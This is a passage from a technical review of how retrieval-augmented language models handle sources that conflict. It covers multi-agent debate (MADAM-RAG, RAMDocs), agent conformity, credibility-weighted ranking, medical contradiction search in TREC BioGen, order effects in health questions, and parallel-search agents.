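The first round protects a minority source better than a pooled prompt does. The agent assigned D reads only the archive record, so the three documents that repeat 1931 can't influence it yet. The aggregator then receives three answers of 1931 and one of 1934, each with an explanation.

The aggregator's next step depends partly on a worked example in its prompt. The example's documents about Michael Jordan contain the dates 1963, 1956 and 1998. The sample answer accepts 1963 for the basketball player and rejects 1998 without giving a reason. A fourth document provides a reason by placing Jordan on a college team in 1982, but the sample answer dismisses it as useless. The example therefore shows the aggregator that it should choose between conflicting dates for the same person, but not how to justify the choice.

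The aggregator must output a list of "all correct answers" followed by an explanation. If it lists only 1931, it hides the conflict. If it lists 1931 and 1934, it treats both as correct, which makes sense for two people called Michael Jordan but not for the opening of one bridge. It can only use the free-text explanation to report that the sources disagree and that the evidence doesn't show which date is correct.

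D's answer could be lost again in the second round. If the first joint answer favours 1931, D's agent has to choose between the archive record and the group's answer. If it switches, the aggregator receives four answers of 1931, and the disagreement from the first round no longer appears.

### The RAMDocs test

Wang, Prasad and colleagues also built RAMDocs, a set of 500 ambiguous questions. On average, each question has 2.20 valid answers and 5.53 documents, of which 3.84 support a valid answer, 0.61 contain a planted error and 1.08 are irrelevant or of low quality. They planted the errors by replacing the correct answer, such as a name or date, in real documents. A reply counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one.

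The other two datasets in the table isolate parts of this problem. FaithEval questions have one correct answer but come with some false documents, while AmbigDocs questions have several valid answers and no planted errors. The table gives the percentage of correct replies.

| Model | Method | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Memory only | 26.7 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
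| Llama 3.3 70B | Pooled prompt | 27.3 | 54.2 | 32.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Astute RAG | 37.1 | 46.8 | 31.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MADAM-RAG | 43.1 | 58.2 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Memory only | 26.4 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Pooled prompt | 38.5 | 41.2 | 20.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Astute RAG | 44.6 | 39.8 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MADAM-RAG | 57.7 | 52.7 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Memory only | 31.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
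| GPT-4o-mini | Pooled prompt | 21.0 | 51.5 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Astute RAG | 34.0 | 15.0 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | MADAM-RAG | 38.5 | 63.0 | 28.0 |

MADAM-RAG came first in all nine comparisons, but its lead on RAMDocs was small. With Llama, it beat the pooled prompt by 1.8 points, or nine questions out of 500. With GPT-4o-mini, its lead was 3 points, which may be only six questions. GPT-4o-mini's score of 2.5 percent from memory is impossible on 500 questions, since it would mean 12.5 correct answers, but all its scores fit a sample of 200. On FaithEval, MADAM-RAG beat the pooled prompt by much more, 15.8 to 19.2 points.

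The researchers changed Astute RAG's final instruction to select all correct answers, so the method's original design of selecting one answer may not explain its low score on AmbigDocs with GPT-4o-mini. They also included the Michael Jordan example in the pooled prompt and the aggregator's prompt, but not in Astute RAG's prompts. Leaving it out may have lowered GPT-4o-mini's score more than Llama's, since Llama scored 46.8 percent with the same prompts.

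RAMDocs tests whether a system can give every valid answer and leave out planted errors, not whether it can report an unresolved dispute. The valid answers concern different people or things that share a name, so they can all be correct. The real conflicts are between a valid answer and a planted error, and a system loses the point if it lists both. The text may offer no way to tell them apart. If one document gives the true date and another gives a false date that was swapped in, the only clue could be the model's memory or some detail that doesn't fit. An honest answer would then report both dates, and RAMDocs would mark it wrong.

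### Is leaving out a valid answer the lesser harm?

The researchers used Llama to test the aggregator and the extra rounds separately. Without the aggregator, they joined the agents' replies together, so any false answer that an agent still supported stayed in the result. On RAMDocs, adding the aggregator in the first round raised F1 from 59.79 to 68.63. F1 combines precision, the share of listed answers that are correct, and recall, the share of correct answers that are listed. With the aggregator, precision rose from 67.41 percent after one round to 68.57 percent after three, while recall tended to fall slightly.

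On FaithEval, the extra rounds of debate raised accuracy by 5.3 points with the aggregator and 21.1 points without it. The larger gain evidently came from agents with false documents changing their answers. Debate could also make an agent with the only correct document change its answer.

Two further tests, each with 200 questions, varied the number of documents. In the first, each question had two valid answers, one supported by a single document and the other by one to three. As the imbalance grew, the pooled prompt's accuracy fell by up to 8 percent, and MADAM-RAG's fell less. In the second, each of two valid answers had one supporting document, and up to three more documents supported a false answer. Accuracy fell by 46 percent for both the pooled prompt and Astute RAG. MADAM-RAG's accuracy also fell but remained higher than theirs at every number of false documents tested.

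Wang, Prasad and colleagues argue that precision matters more than recall when sources conflict, because repeating misinformation may do more harm than missing a correct answer. On this view, a system should omit answers it is unsure about, which is reasonable when an omitted answer is probably false and the reader loses little without it.

The argument is weaker when the reader needs the omitted answer. Someone who wants the professor's birth year and gets only 1963, the basketball player's, has received a wrong answer. Omission can also make an answer look more certain than the evidence allows. If the system drops 1934 because it doubts that date, the reader sees 1931 with no sign of doubt. And if three old pages call a product safe and one new notice announces a recall, leaving out the notice is the more dangerous mistake. A system can usually avoid choosing between stating a doubtful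 claim as fact and omitting it by attributing the claim to its source.

### When agents give in to the majority

Several studies have found that debating models tend to adopt the majority's answer. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) measured how often Qwen3-8B agents with the right answer switched to a wrong majority's answer. In ordinary debate, they switched 43.3 and 51.4 percent of the time on two sets of mathematics problems, 22.5 percent on science questions and 41.7 percent on questions about common misconceptions. The paper's own method, DEAR, trains agents to choose which of the others to take into account, and it reduced these rates to between 12.5 and 18.3 percent.

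Following the majority often helps. In ordinary debate, 65 to 79 percent of agents with a wrong answer switched to the right one when the majority was correct. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that agents who began in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97 percent of the time, but agents facing a wrong majority did worse. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) reports that groups can even become unanimous about a wrong answer.

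A model that changes its answer during a debate may be conforming to the other agents, or it may simply have reconsidered. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) therefore compares debating agents with agents that reconsider alone. The paper also cites earlier research in which the vote before the debate accounted for much of the improvement credited to debating.

Agents that switch to the majority's answer may still hold information that supports their first answer. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined activations, the numbers a model computes internally, in four models answering questions that required an intermediate fact. In all four models, agents that had switched still represented the intermediate fact behind their original answer when the researchers hid or removed that answer. When the original answer stayed visible, the Llama model retained almost nothing of that fact. Counting final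 answers can therefore overstate how much real agreement a debate has produced.

Hiding Qwen3.5-4B's own earlier answer also raised its conformity rate from 8 to 89 percent. This may matter for MADAM-RAG because, according to its formula, an agent in a later round receives the question, its document and the previous joint answer, but not its own previous reply. Rereading the document might limit conformity just as well as seeing that reply would. The conformity studies don't settle this, since they didn't test agents that each held a different retrieved document.

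### Tests of similar systems in 2026

The models in the RAMDocs table date from 2024, and newer ones may do considerably better, but a better model doesn't automatically make debate work. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) rebuilt MADAM-RAG with GPT-5-mini and tested it on 921 Natural Questions queries with ten documents each. With no planted text in the documents, MADAM-RAG answered 56.6 percent of the questions correctly and gave no answer to 41.4 percent. The three other systems, including ordinary RAG, answered about 92 percent correctly.

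One possible reason is that Korn guaranteed the answer in only one of the ten documents. If the agents assigned to the other nine report no answer, the aggregator may treat the lone answer as doubtful. In RAMDocs, by contrast, more than two thirds of the documents support a valid answer.

Korn suggests that differences from the original system may also have contributed. For example, the published MADAM-RAG code gives agents one another's full replies, whereas the paper describes giving them a summary from the aggregator. With the code, D's agent would read three separate replies that answer 1931, which could make it more likely to conform.

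Debate may be unnecessary if the goal is only to list the competing answers. *X-MADAM-RAG* (Kang, Fu and Zhao, 2026) replaces it with fixed rules. A model extracts a candidate answer from each document, and ordinary software groups identical candidates. If there is one group, the system gives that answer. If there are several, it lists the conflicting answers, and if there are none, it abstains. Given 1931 from A, B and C and 1934 from D, this system would always report both years, so the copies could not outvote the archive record.

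The system's accuracy then depends on the extraction step. Kang and colleagues tested the system on 300 Chinese and English examples built from RAMDocs, using the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The system expressed every conflict, compared with 74 percent for a pooled prompt, and was 97 percent accurate overall. But the documents used stock phrases such as "the answer is", and a simple pattern-matching program scored 100 percent. When the researchers removed those phrases from 100 examples, the system's accuracy fell to 30 percent, below the pooled prompt's 65 percent. With perfect extraction, the same grouping rules still scored 100 percent.

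*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) also uses material from RAMDocs, but for a different task, deleting as few claims as possible until the rest are consistent. The paper points out that comparing claims in pairs can miss a conflict. Suppose one page says construction of the bridge began in 1930, another says it took three years, and a third says the bridge opened in 1931, as soon as it was finished. Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three. The paper's method searches for minimal conflicts like this one and removes a claim from each. It kept substantially more valid claims than asking a model to judge all the claims at once.

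For the original four passages, however, this goal favours deleting D, as ReliabilityRAG does. The method can also return a list of the conflicts it found, which an application could use to tell the reader about 1934.

### Using source credibility: ConflictRAG

Counting documents or agents can't show which source deserves more trust. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested RAG systems on conflicting evidence from different outlets in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*. The systems had particular trouble when the outlets differed in credibility. Adding background information about the outlets during search and answer writing improved the results.

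*ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds such judgements into a complete pipeline. A small classifier compares every pair of retrieved documents and passes uncertain cases to a language model. The system treats three types of conflict differently. For facts that changed over time, it favours the latest source and mentions the change. For differing opinions, it presents every view with its source. For contradictory facts, it ranks the documents by a weighted combination of scores for authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the other documents.

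The weights depend on how much the scores differ:

weight of a criterion = (1 − *E*) / sum over all criteria of (1 − *E*)

Here *E* is the entropy of a criterion's scores across the documents, scaled so that it equals 1 when every document has the same score. A criterion that doesn't distinguish between the documents therefore gets no weight. The system then compares each document with an imaginary best document and an imaginary worst one:

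closeness = distance from worst / (distance from worst + distance from best)

The method selects the document with the highest closeness. For the bridge, D should score well on authority and badly on consistency, because three pages contradict it. The researchers acknowledge that the consistency criterion can favour a wrong majority, but removing it lowered accuracy by only 2.1 percent. Authority and recency had the largest average weights, at 0.312 and 0.245. Recency could wrongly count against D, since a new page that repeats the year 1931 is more recent than an old archive record. If the classifier mistook the conflict for a change over time, the method would simply select the newest page. The classifier identified the conflict type correctly for 74.3 percent of pairs in one dataset and 65.7 percent in another.

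Whichever year is chosen, the system instructs the model to mention the conflict and name its sources. This is its main advantage over Astute RAG and MADAM-RAG for a reader who wants to know about the dispute.

On 200 factual conflicts, the weighted ranking matched people's preferred source in 82.7 percent of cases, compared with 78.3 percent when a language model chose directly. The next table shows the percentage of correct answers for the whole system when GPT-4o-mini writes the answers. In the single conflict prompt, the model finds, classifies and resolves conflicts in one step.

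| Method | ConflictQA | NQ-Conflict | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 49.2 | 53.4 | 46.8 |
| Single conflict prompt | 63.1 | 65.3 | 60.5 |
| ConflictRAG | 68.9 | 71.4 | 65.8 |

The single prompt achieved 66 to 72 percent of ConflictRAG's improvement over ordinary RAG. ConflictRAG still led by 5.3 to 6.1 points, but part of that lead came from the format of its answers. When the researchers removed the notes about conflicts before grading, ConflictRAG lost 2.2 to 2.5 points.

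In another experiment, removing the step that adds notes about conflicts lowered correctness on NQ-Conflict only from 71.4 to 70.1 percent, but lowered the transparency rating from 4.35 to 1.42 out of 5. Correctness scores therefore reveal little about what readers learn, and a developer who looked only at correctness might remove the step as unnecessary.

### Training a model to judge the documents first

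*From Facts to Conclusions* (Mishra, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, describes a trained alternative. It is an earlier version of the method described under false balance, in which a model judges each document, then identifies the type of conflict, and only then answers or declines.

All four bridge passages should pass the first stage, because each supports an answer to the question. The reader could lose 1934 at the second stage. If the model classifies the conflict as a difference of opinion or research, it should present both years, but if it classifies it as misinformation, it should drop the year it considers false.

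In the workshop results, training raised answer correctness from 0.069 to 0.883 for a Qwen model and from 0.604 to 0.930 for a Mistral model. The share of replies that suited the type of conflict rose from 0.074 to 0.722 for Qwen. However, the test had only 54 questions, and Qwen's starting scores were close to zero.

The later test by Mishra and colleagues, with 736 questions, found much less improvement in how models handled conflicts. With detailed instructions, Qwen2.5-7B's replies suited the conflict 81.1 percent of the time before training and 78.0 percent afterwards. In seven of 12 combinations of model and prompt, training increased the share of replies that adopted the correct conclusion, a result consistent with chance. Telling the trained models the correct type of conflict helped by only 1.3 points on average, compared with 24 points in the CONFLICTS experiment. Training did clearly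 improve the models' decisions about when to decline to answer.

### The cost in model calls

The methods differ greatly in how often they run a language model. The table assumes ten retrieved documents.

| Method | Calls per question | What the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled prompt or single conflict prompt | 1 | All the documents |
| Trained three-stage model | 1 | All the documents |
| Astute RAG, default settings | 2 | The question, then the documents and the memory passage |
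| ConflictRAG | About 12 to compare pairs, plus several others | Mostly two documents at a time |
| MADAM-RAG | 22 to 33 | One document per agent, or all the agents' replies |

MADAM-RAG needs ten agent calls and one aggregator call per round. It runs at least two rounds because it has to check whether any agent changed its answer. For ConflictRAG, ten documents form 45 pairs. The estimate assumes the language model handles 27 percent of them, as in the paper's test. The other calls check the model's memory, score the sources and write the answer.

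Comparing the methods by number of calls overstates some differences in computing and time. Each MADAM-RAG agent reads only one document, and the agents in a round could run at the same time, although Korn notes that the original code runs them one after another. The trained model makes a single call, but its output is about ten times as long as that of a model trained to write only the answer. Astute RAG used less than 5 percent more tokens than ordinary RAG.

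## Searching separately for contradicting evidence: medical question answering

MADAM-RAG and similar methods can only sort or debate documents that a search has already found. Some medical researchers therefore search separately for contradicting evidence and reserve places for the results.

### The BioGen task

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs TREC, a yearly evaluation of search systems. One of its 2025 challenges, BioGen, tested this kind of search. *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track* (Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues) describes two tasks. In the first, a system receives a health question, one sentence of an answer and the citations that already support it. For example, the question might be "How can I lower my cortisol level?" and the sentence that stress management can help. The system must find up to three more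 abstracts that support the sentence and up to three that contradict it, and list the contradicting ones first. It searches 26.8 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The test had 194 sentences from answers to 40 questions. In the second task, the system writes its own answer of up to 250 words, with citations for each sentence.

In the first task, a contradicting study can be retrieved without outranking the supporting ones, which it would have to do in a merged ranking. Similarly, a search for evidence against "The bridge opened in 1931" would leave out A, B and C, so the archive record, D, could stay in the results no matter how many pages repeated 1931.

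### Two searches with different rules

Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Negation is Not Semantic*, describe a system that GE HealthCare entered in BioGen. They argue that ordinary similarity search is poor at finding contradictions because it measures whether two texts share a topic, not whether they agree. Suppose one study reports that a biomarker correlates with a disease, and another finds no association after adjusting for other factors. Both mention the same biomarker and disease, so their vectors may be close together, and the "no" may hardly change the score. Their system therefore runs two keyword searches and treats the results differently:

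| Step | Supporting search | Contradicting search |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search with BM25 | Takes the top 100 abstracts | Takes the top 1,000 abstracts |
| Filter | Removes abstracts that the sentence already cites | Keeps only sentences with a negation pattern, such as "no evidence of" |
| Model | Ranks the abstracts by relevance | Checks whether each remaining sentence contradicts the claim |
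| Output | The three best abstracts | The first three contradictions, in BM25 order |

The search for contradicting evidence goes deeper because contradictions are rare. The system never merges the two lists or weighs one against the other, so both kinds of evidence reach the output.

### What the negation filter contributed

BioGen had no labelled examples for development, so Sahoo and colleagues tested five versions on 188 claims from SciFact, a collection of 5,183 abstracts with labels for support and contradiction. The table gives mean reciprocal rank, which is the average score over all claims. A claim scores 1 if the first correct abstract is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, and so on.

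| Search method | Negation filter | Supporting evidence | Contradicting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | No | 0.927 | 0.109 |
| Keywords and vectors, merged by rank | None described | 0.859 | 0.385 |
| Vectors, with 25 negatively worded queries | No, but a small bonus for negation words | 0.988 | 0.023 |
| Vectors | Yes | 0.786 | 0.766 |
| Keywords (final system) | Yes | 0.810 | 0.750 |

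The filter made much more difference than the choice between keyword and vector search. Keyword search failed almost completely without the filter. When both methods used it, vector search did slightly better on contradictions, but the gap was only about one claim out of 64. The final system also took 1,000 results instead of 500, but the additional results rank below the others and probably explain little of the gain. Sahoo and colleagues chose keyword search because its combined score was slightly higher and a vector index of PubMed would need far more memory and computing power.

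The version with 25 queries used phrases such as "no effect of" and "fails to show" to look for opposing studies. Its very low score may come from the way it ranked the results. The system checked each abstract against the claim in both directions, averaged the probabilities and used this formula:

score = P(contradiction) − 0.5 × P(agreement) + a bonus of up to 0.1 for negation words

One claim stated that expression of the gene ALDH1 is associated with better breast cancer outcomes, but an abstract linked it to a poor prognosis. The model gave contradiction a probability of 0.99 in one direction and agreement a probability of 1.00 in the other. Averaging the two directions reduced the probability of contradiction to 0.50, although the contradiction was clear, and the final score was 0.27.

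The negation filter can miss contradictions. In the same abstract, "correlated with poor prognosis" contradicts the claim without using a negation word, so the filter would probably remove that sentence. It would also remove "The bridge opened in 1934" but keep "The bridge did not open until 1934". A separate search keeps a contradicting source only if the system can recognise the contradiction.

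### The official scores

Contradictions were much harder to find in the real task. A language model judged the citations from every run. The table shows some of the results, with scores out of 100.

| Run | Support F1 | Contradiction precision | Contradiction recall | Contradiction F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoLab, run 2 | 53.41 | 14.09 | 19.42 | 15.67 |
| InfoLab, run 6 | 67.23 | 12.71 | 17.65 | 14.15 |
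| GE HealthCare | 53.53 | 6.62 | 14.00 | 8.57 |
| Organisers' baseline | 44.34 | 3.44 | 8.08 | 4.67 |
| Dalhousie, better of two runs | 55.53 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 1.20 |

GE HealthCare's system came second among the teams at finding contradicting abstracts, but according to the judge, on average fewer than 7 percent of the abstracts it listed as contradicting a sentence did. An application that displayed the whole list would mostly show readers disagreements that don't exist.

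Scores are lower than in development partly because the collection is larger. The top 1,000 results cover 19 percent of the SciFact abstracts but only 0.004 percent of the PubMed ones. Some sentences may also have no study that contradicts them. One just defines cannabidiol as a chemical found in cannabis, and all of them came from answers that experts had already curated.

Experts also assessed 244 abstracts for ten of the questions. GE HealthCare's contradiction precision was 5 percent, the third highest of the eight runs they scored. Sahoo and colleagues write that only three of these runs found contradictions the experts confirmed, but their results table shows five.

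According to NIST's *Proceedings* (2025), the Dalhousie team turned each question and answer sentence into separate supportive and contradictory queries, then asked a language model to classify the results, but both of the team's runs still scored below the baseline on contradiction.

The experiments also don't show whether a separate search improves written answers, because GE HealthCare ran out of time to include the contradicting search in its entry for the second task. It prompted the model to state conflicts explicitly but gave it only abstracts from the ordinary relevance search. None of the model's citations contradicted the sentence they accompanied, which counts as a success in that task, but a system could get the same perfect score without searching for opposing studies.

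### The same two pages in a different order

Even when a search finds both sides, the model may take whichever side it reads first. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) tests this with health questions such as "Can coffee help you lose weight?" Each of its 920 items pairs a question with two web pages, one supporting the answer that scientific evidence favours and one opposing it. These are ordinary health pages, not medical studies, and average 2,347 words.

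The researchers presented each item in five ways: with no page, with each page alone, and with both pages in each order. The model could answer only yes or no. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) repeated the test with six open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. The table compares the six models' average accuracy with GPT-4o's in the original study.

| Pages in the prompt | Six open models, 2026 | GPT-4o, 2025 |
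|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 77.5% |
| Correct page only | 91.6% | 97.5% |
| Incorrect page only | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| Correct page, then incorrect page | 82.5% | 94.5% |
| Incorrect page, then correct page | 71.4% | 81.1% |

Putting the incorrect page first lowered the open models' scores by 11 points on average and GPT-4o's by 13 points. The correct answer is "no" for 73.5 percent of the items, so four of the six open models would have done better in that condition by always answering "no".

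| Model | Accuracy, correct page first | Accuracy, incorrect page first | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 61.5% | 25.1% |
| Meditron3-8B | 78.5% | 71.3% | 16.5% |
| Phi-4 | 84.7% | 65.3% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.6% | 72.9% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.1% | 75.9% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.6% | 81.5% | 11.4% |

Accuracy alone understates the effect of order. Qwen3.5-9B lost only 2.1 points of accuracy, which was not statistically significant, but changed 11.4 percent of its answers. Roughly 62 answers went from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, so most of the changes cancelled out.

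The models' confidence did not reveal the problem either. When Han and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether exercise can lower cholesterol, it answered yes when the correct page came first and no when the order was reversed, with almost complete certainty both times.

In the original study, four of the six small open models did better when the correct page came second rather than first, though sometimes by a tiny margin. Meditron3-8B, a medical model that both studies tested, scored 79.6 and 79.8 percent in the two orders in 2025, but 78.5 and 71.3 percent in 2026. Han and colleagues added each model's chat formatting to the prompts where available, which may have contributed to the difference. Developers therefore can't rely on putting the best source in a particular position.

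The 920 items contain only 81 different questions, so the statistical evidence is also less secure than the number of items suggests. Han and colleagues treated every pair of pages as a separate observation in their significance tests, although a model may behave similarly whenever the same question appears. The yes-or-no format also prevented the models from indicating that the pages disagreed.

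### A rule for declining to answer

Han and colleagues tested a rule that withholds the riskiest answers. It starts with the model's confidence and subtracts a penalty for the estimated risk that the answer is wrong:

score = 0.5 × confidence − 0.5 × risk

A separate detector estimates the risk, using the model's confidence and vectors that represent the question and the pages. The researchers trained it to recognise wrong answers the model had given with more than 70 percent confidence. Suppose two answers both have a confidence of 0.95, but their risks are 0.1 and 0.8. Their scores are 0.425 and 0.075, so the system would withhold the second answer first.

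The next table shows how much more accurate the remaining answers were than if the system had chosen them by confidence alone.

| Share of questions to answer | Incorrect page only | Incorrect page, then correct page |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | +7.2 points | +3.6 points |
| 50% | +20.4 points | +10.4 points |
| 25% | +33.4 points | +14.4 points |

When Llama-3.1-8B was given the incorrect page first, 89.1 percent of the answers the rule kept at its strictest setting were correct, compared with 70.2 percent using confidence alone.

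These gains may not carry over to a working system. The researchers trained and tested a separate detector for each arrangement of pages, but a real system has no label showing whether its search returned an incorrect page or put one first. The small number of questions may also have raised the detectors' scores. A random split of the 920 items would put most questions in both the training and test sets, so a detector could learn which questions the model usually gets wrong.

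The detector estimates the risk of error rather than looking for conflict itself, although the researchers call its score "conflict-aware". Its largest gains came when the prompt contained only one page, so there were no conflicting sources. Declining to answer can protect a patient from bad advice, but the patient doesn't learn what the sources disagree about.

### Contradictory research abstracts

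HealthContradict uses web pages, some of which are wrong. In *When Evidence Contradicts*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) studied disagreement among PubMed abstracts. They took 1,476 medicines from Australia's official consumer leaflets and asked six standard questions about each, such as how to use it and what side effects it has. For each question that had search results, they collected up to 20 abstracts from different years. A language model compared similar sentences from each pair of abstracts and estimated the probability that they contradicted each other.

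Five models answered the questions using five abstracts at a time. The researchers chose the abstracts in three ways: those that best matched the question, with some preference for variety and recent work; those that most contradicted the other abstracts; and those that least contradicted them. They scored the answers mainly by how closely they matched the official leaflet in wording and meaning.

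Javadi and colleagues report that contradictory abstracts reduced word overlap by an average of 18.2 percent, but their results table shows a drop of about 12.6 percent, from 0.131 with the best-matching abstracts to 0.114 with the most contradictory ones. Overlap was 0.118 with the least contradictory abstracts, so about three quarters of the drop occurred even when the researchers had tried to avoid contradictions. Most of the drop probably came from using abstracts that matched the question less well.

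Like exact match, word overlap can penalise an answer for explaining a disagreement. The study is therefore weak evidence that contradictions make medical answers worse, and it doesn't measure how often models hide them.

### Different patients, doses or outcomes

Many medical findings that appear to conflict answer slightly different questions. In the cholesterol example, the page labelled correct says exercise can raise HDL, the protective form of cholesterol, and lower triglycerides, another type of fat in the blood. The page labelled incorrect says exercise doesn't directly lower cholesterol. Both statements could be true because they concern different outcomes. A useful answer would specify which blood measurements change, but the test allowed only yes or no.

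*BioDivergence* (Hossain, Jennifer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving the antibiotic colistin. Laboratories use a threshold concentration to decide whether bacteria are susceptible to a drug. One claim is that a threshold of 2 milligrams per litre correctly identifies susceptible bacteria in Greek intensive care units. Another is that the same threshold misclassifies 30 percent of resistant bacteria in a Thai study. A simple contradiction detector would flag the pair, but differences in location, bacterial strain and laboratory method could explain both results.

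The BioDivergence benchmark tests whether a model can identify why two findings differ. It contains 11,865 pairs of claims and 13 categories of possible explanation, including the patients, the treatment, the disease subtype and the outcome measured. The best result in the main comparison was an F1 of only 0.401 for recognising conflicts that context explains.

The labels are too uncertain to show how often context explains medical conflicts. Language models and simple rules produced them, and experts did not fully review them. When a model from another family labelled a sample, it agreed with the original labels 64 percent of the time, which is not much better than chance given how common each label is. The first release also has enough examples to reliably test only two categories, conflicts that context explains and no conflict, so it can't reliably test whether a model distinguishes an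 apparent contradiction from a direct one.

Another approach is to include the context in the search. *Too much evidence, too little time* (Bâra and Oprea, 2026) describes SCEPTER, a system for clinicians that turns a patient's case into competing explanations. It writes several PubMed queries for each explanation, specifying the patients, the treatment, the comparison and the outcome. It then extracts claims from the studies and reports contradictions separately instead of blending them into a summary. In 150 test cases, it reduced an average of 576 papers to three recommendations. Keeping the contradictions visible matters when so many papers are reduced to so few recommendations, but the size of the reduction doesn't show whether the system identified the right conflicts.

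A good answer states the conditions under which each finding holds. If one trial finds that 40 milligrams of a drug prevents strokes in people over 70, and another finds no benefit from 10 milligrams in people under 50, the answer should give the dose and age group for both. "The drug works only in older people" would be unsupported, because the difference in dose could also explain the results. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that retrieval systems can be dangerous medical communicators even when their statements accurately reflect the source documents. For example, an accurate sentence about the first trial could mislead a younger patient if it left out the participants' ages.

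The BioGen organisers' sample answer about tonsils does part of this. It reports that most studies link enlarged tonsils to misaligned teeth, with the type of misalignment depending on where the enlargement is. It then reports that another study found no link with tonsil size. Each finding has its own citations, so readers can still see the minority result. The answer doesn't explain whether that study examined different children or measured their tonsils differently.

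## Search products and research agents that write one answer from many searches

Some medical systems deliberately search for contradicting evidence. Search engines and research agents also run many searches for one question, but mainly to cover more of the subject. Each extra search may find a source that disagrees with the others, or just another copy of a popular page. The system then has to reduce the results to a single answer.

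### Query fan-out

Google calls its version of parallel search "query fan-out". Its guide for website owners defines this as a set of related queries that a model generates and runs at the same time to find more results for the user's question. Google Search uses it in AI Overviews, which are summaries on the results page, and in AI Mode, which answers questions in a conversation. In Google's example, someone asks how to fix a weedy lawn, and the model searches separately for herbicides, chemical-free methods and ways to prevent weeds.

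These queries divide the subject into parts. A page about herbicides and a page about prevention can both be right, so combining them hides no disagreement. A question about the year a bridge opened can't be divided this way, and most of the extra queries would look for the same fact in different words. According to the guide, the answer comes with links to pages that support it, but the guide gives no rule for handling retrieved pages that contradict the answer.

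In May 2025, Google's *AI in Search* introduced Deep Search, a research feature in AI Mode that can run hundreds of searches, reason across the results and write a cited report in a few minutes. In an April 2026 interview covered by PPC Land's *Google's search chief reveals the real shape of AI Mode*, Google's head of search called fan-out the "biggest leap forward" in AI Mode. According to Search Engine Journal, Nikola Todorovic, a director at Google Search, said the system splits a complex question into parallel sub-queries, retrieves results for each and combines them into one answer.

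Google holds supporting pages to a higher standard of reliability on subjects such as health and money. On many of these questions, AI Overviews also include advice to consult an expert or check the information. This advice is sensible, but because it appears on many medical answers, readers can't use it to tell which ones rest on disputed evidence.

More is known about how open-source research agents work. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two of them. In ByteDance's DeerFlow, a planner divides the task, a researcher searches and keeps the retrieved documents, and a reporter writes the report from them. WebThinker splits the task into finer questions, compresses what it retrieves into a "document memory", and drafts and edits the report section by section. If both found the archive record (D) in the bridge example, DeerFlow's reporter would receive the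 record's text, but WebThinker's final draft might depend on a summary that had left out 1934.

### Three searches and a written note

In May 2026, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging*, introduced MultiSearch, an agent that merges its results after every round of searching:

1. The model writes three queries. It may reword the question, add related terms or split the question into smaller ones.
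2. The system retrieves three passages for each query and removes repetitive or irrelevant ones.
3. The model writes a note that combines the useful information.
4. It then searches again, up to a limit of four rounds, or gives a short final answer.

One test question was whether Portland International Airport and Gerald R. Ford International Airport are both in Oregon. An agent that ran a single search found only a page about Portland and answered yes. MultiSearch looked up each airport separately, found that Gerald R. Ford is in Michigan, and answered no.

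Across seven question sets, the version with 3 billion parameters gave exactly the right answer 42.2 percent of the time, compared with 40.5 percent for AutoRefine, the strongest earlier method in the comparison. With 7 billion parameters, the scores were 44.5 and about 43.4 percent. The researchers also removed parts of the system one after another, using a different 3-billion-parameter version:

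| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 41.6% |
| No training reward for good notes | 40.4% |
| No reward for multiple queries either | 39.7% |
| No notes either | 38.6% |
| One query at a time | 37.4% |

The notes and the parallel queries therefore each added about one point, and the rewards for using them well added about two. When a separate, untrained model of the same size wrote the notes, accuracy fell to 35.5 percent, which is lower than the score without any notes. This suggests that a poor merging step can be worse than none.

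The rewards also affect what the agent learns to do with a conflict. A note earns a bonus of 0.1 if it contains the reference answer and the final answer is at least partly correct. If the reference answer for the bridge is 1931, a note that leaves out 1934 earns the same bonus as one that includes it. The main reward measures word overlap between the final answer and the reference:

reward = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

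The answer "1931" scores 1, and "1931 or 1934" scores 2 × 1 / (3 + 1), or 0.5. Training therefore doesn't reward the agent for recording the second year in its notes, and it lowers the reward for including that year in the answer.

The retrieved passages stay in the model's context beside the MultiSearch note, so if the note omits something, the model could still return to D in a later round. In systems that pass on only the merged text, the model can't go back to the passages this way.

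### Merging passages in layers

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents MergeRAG, a system of this kind designed to fit information from many passages into a short prompt. A language model merges low-ranked passages in pairs, rather than discarding them, and keeps only what helps to answer the question. Each merged passage replaces the two originals, and the process repeats until the text is short enough.

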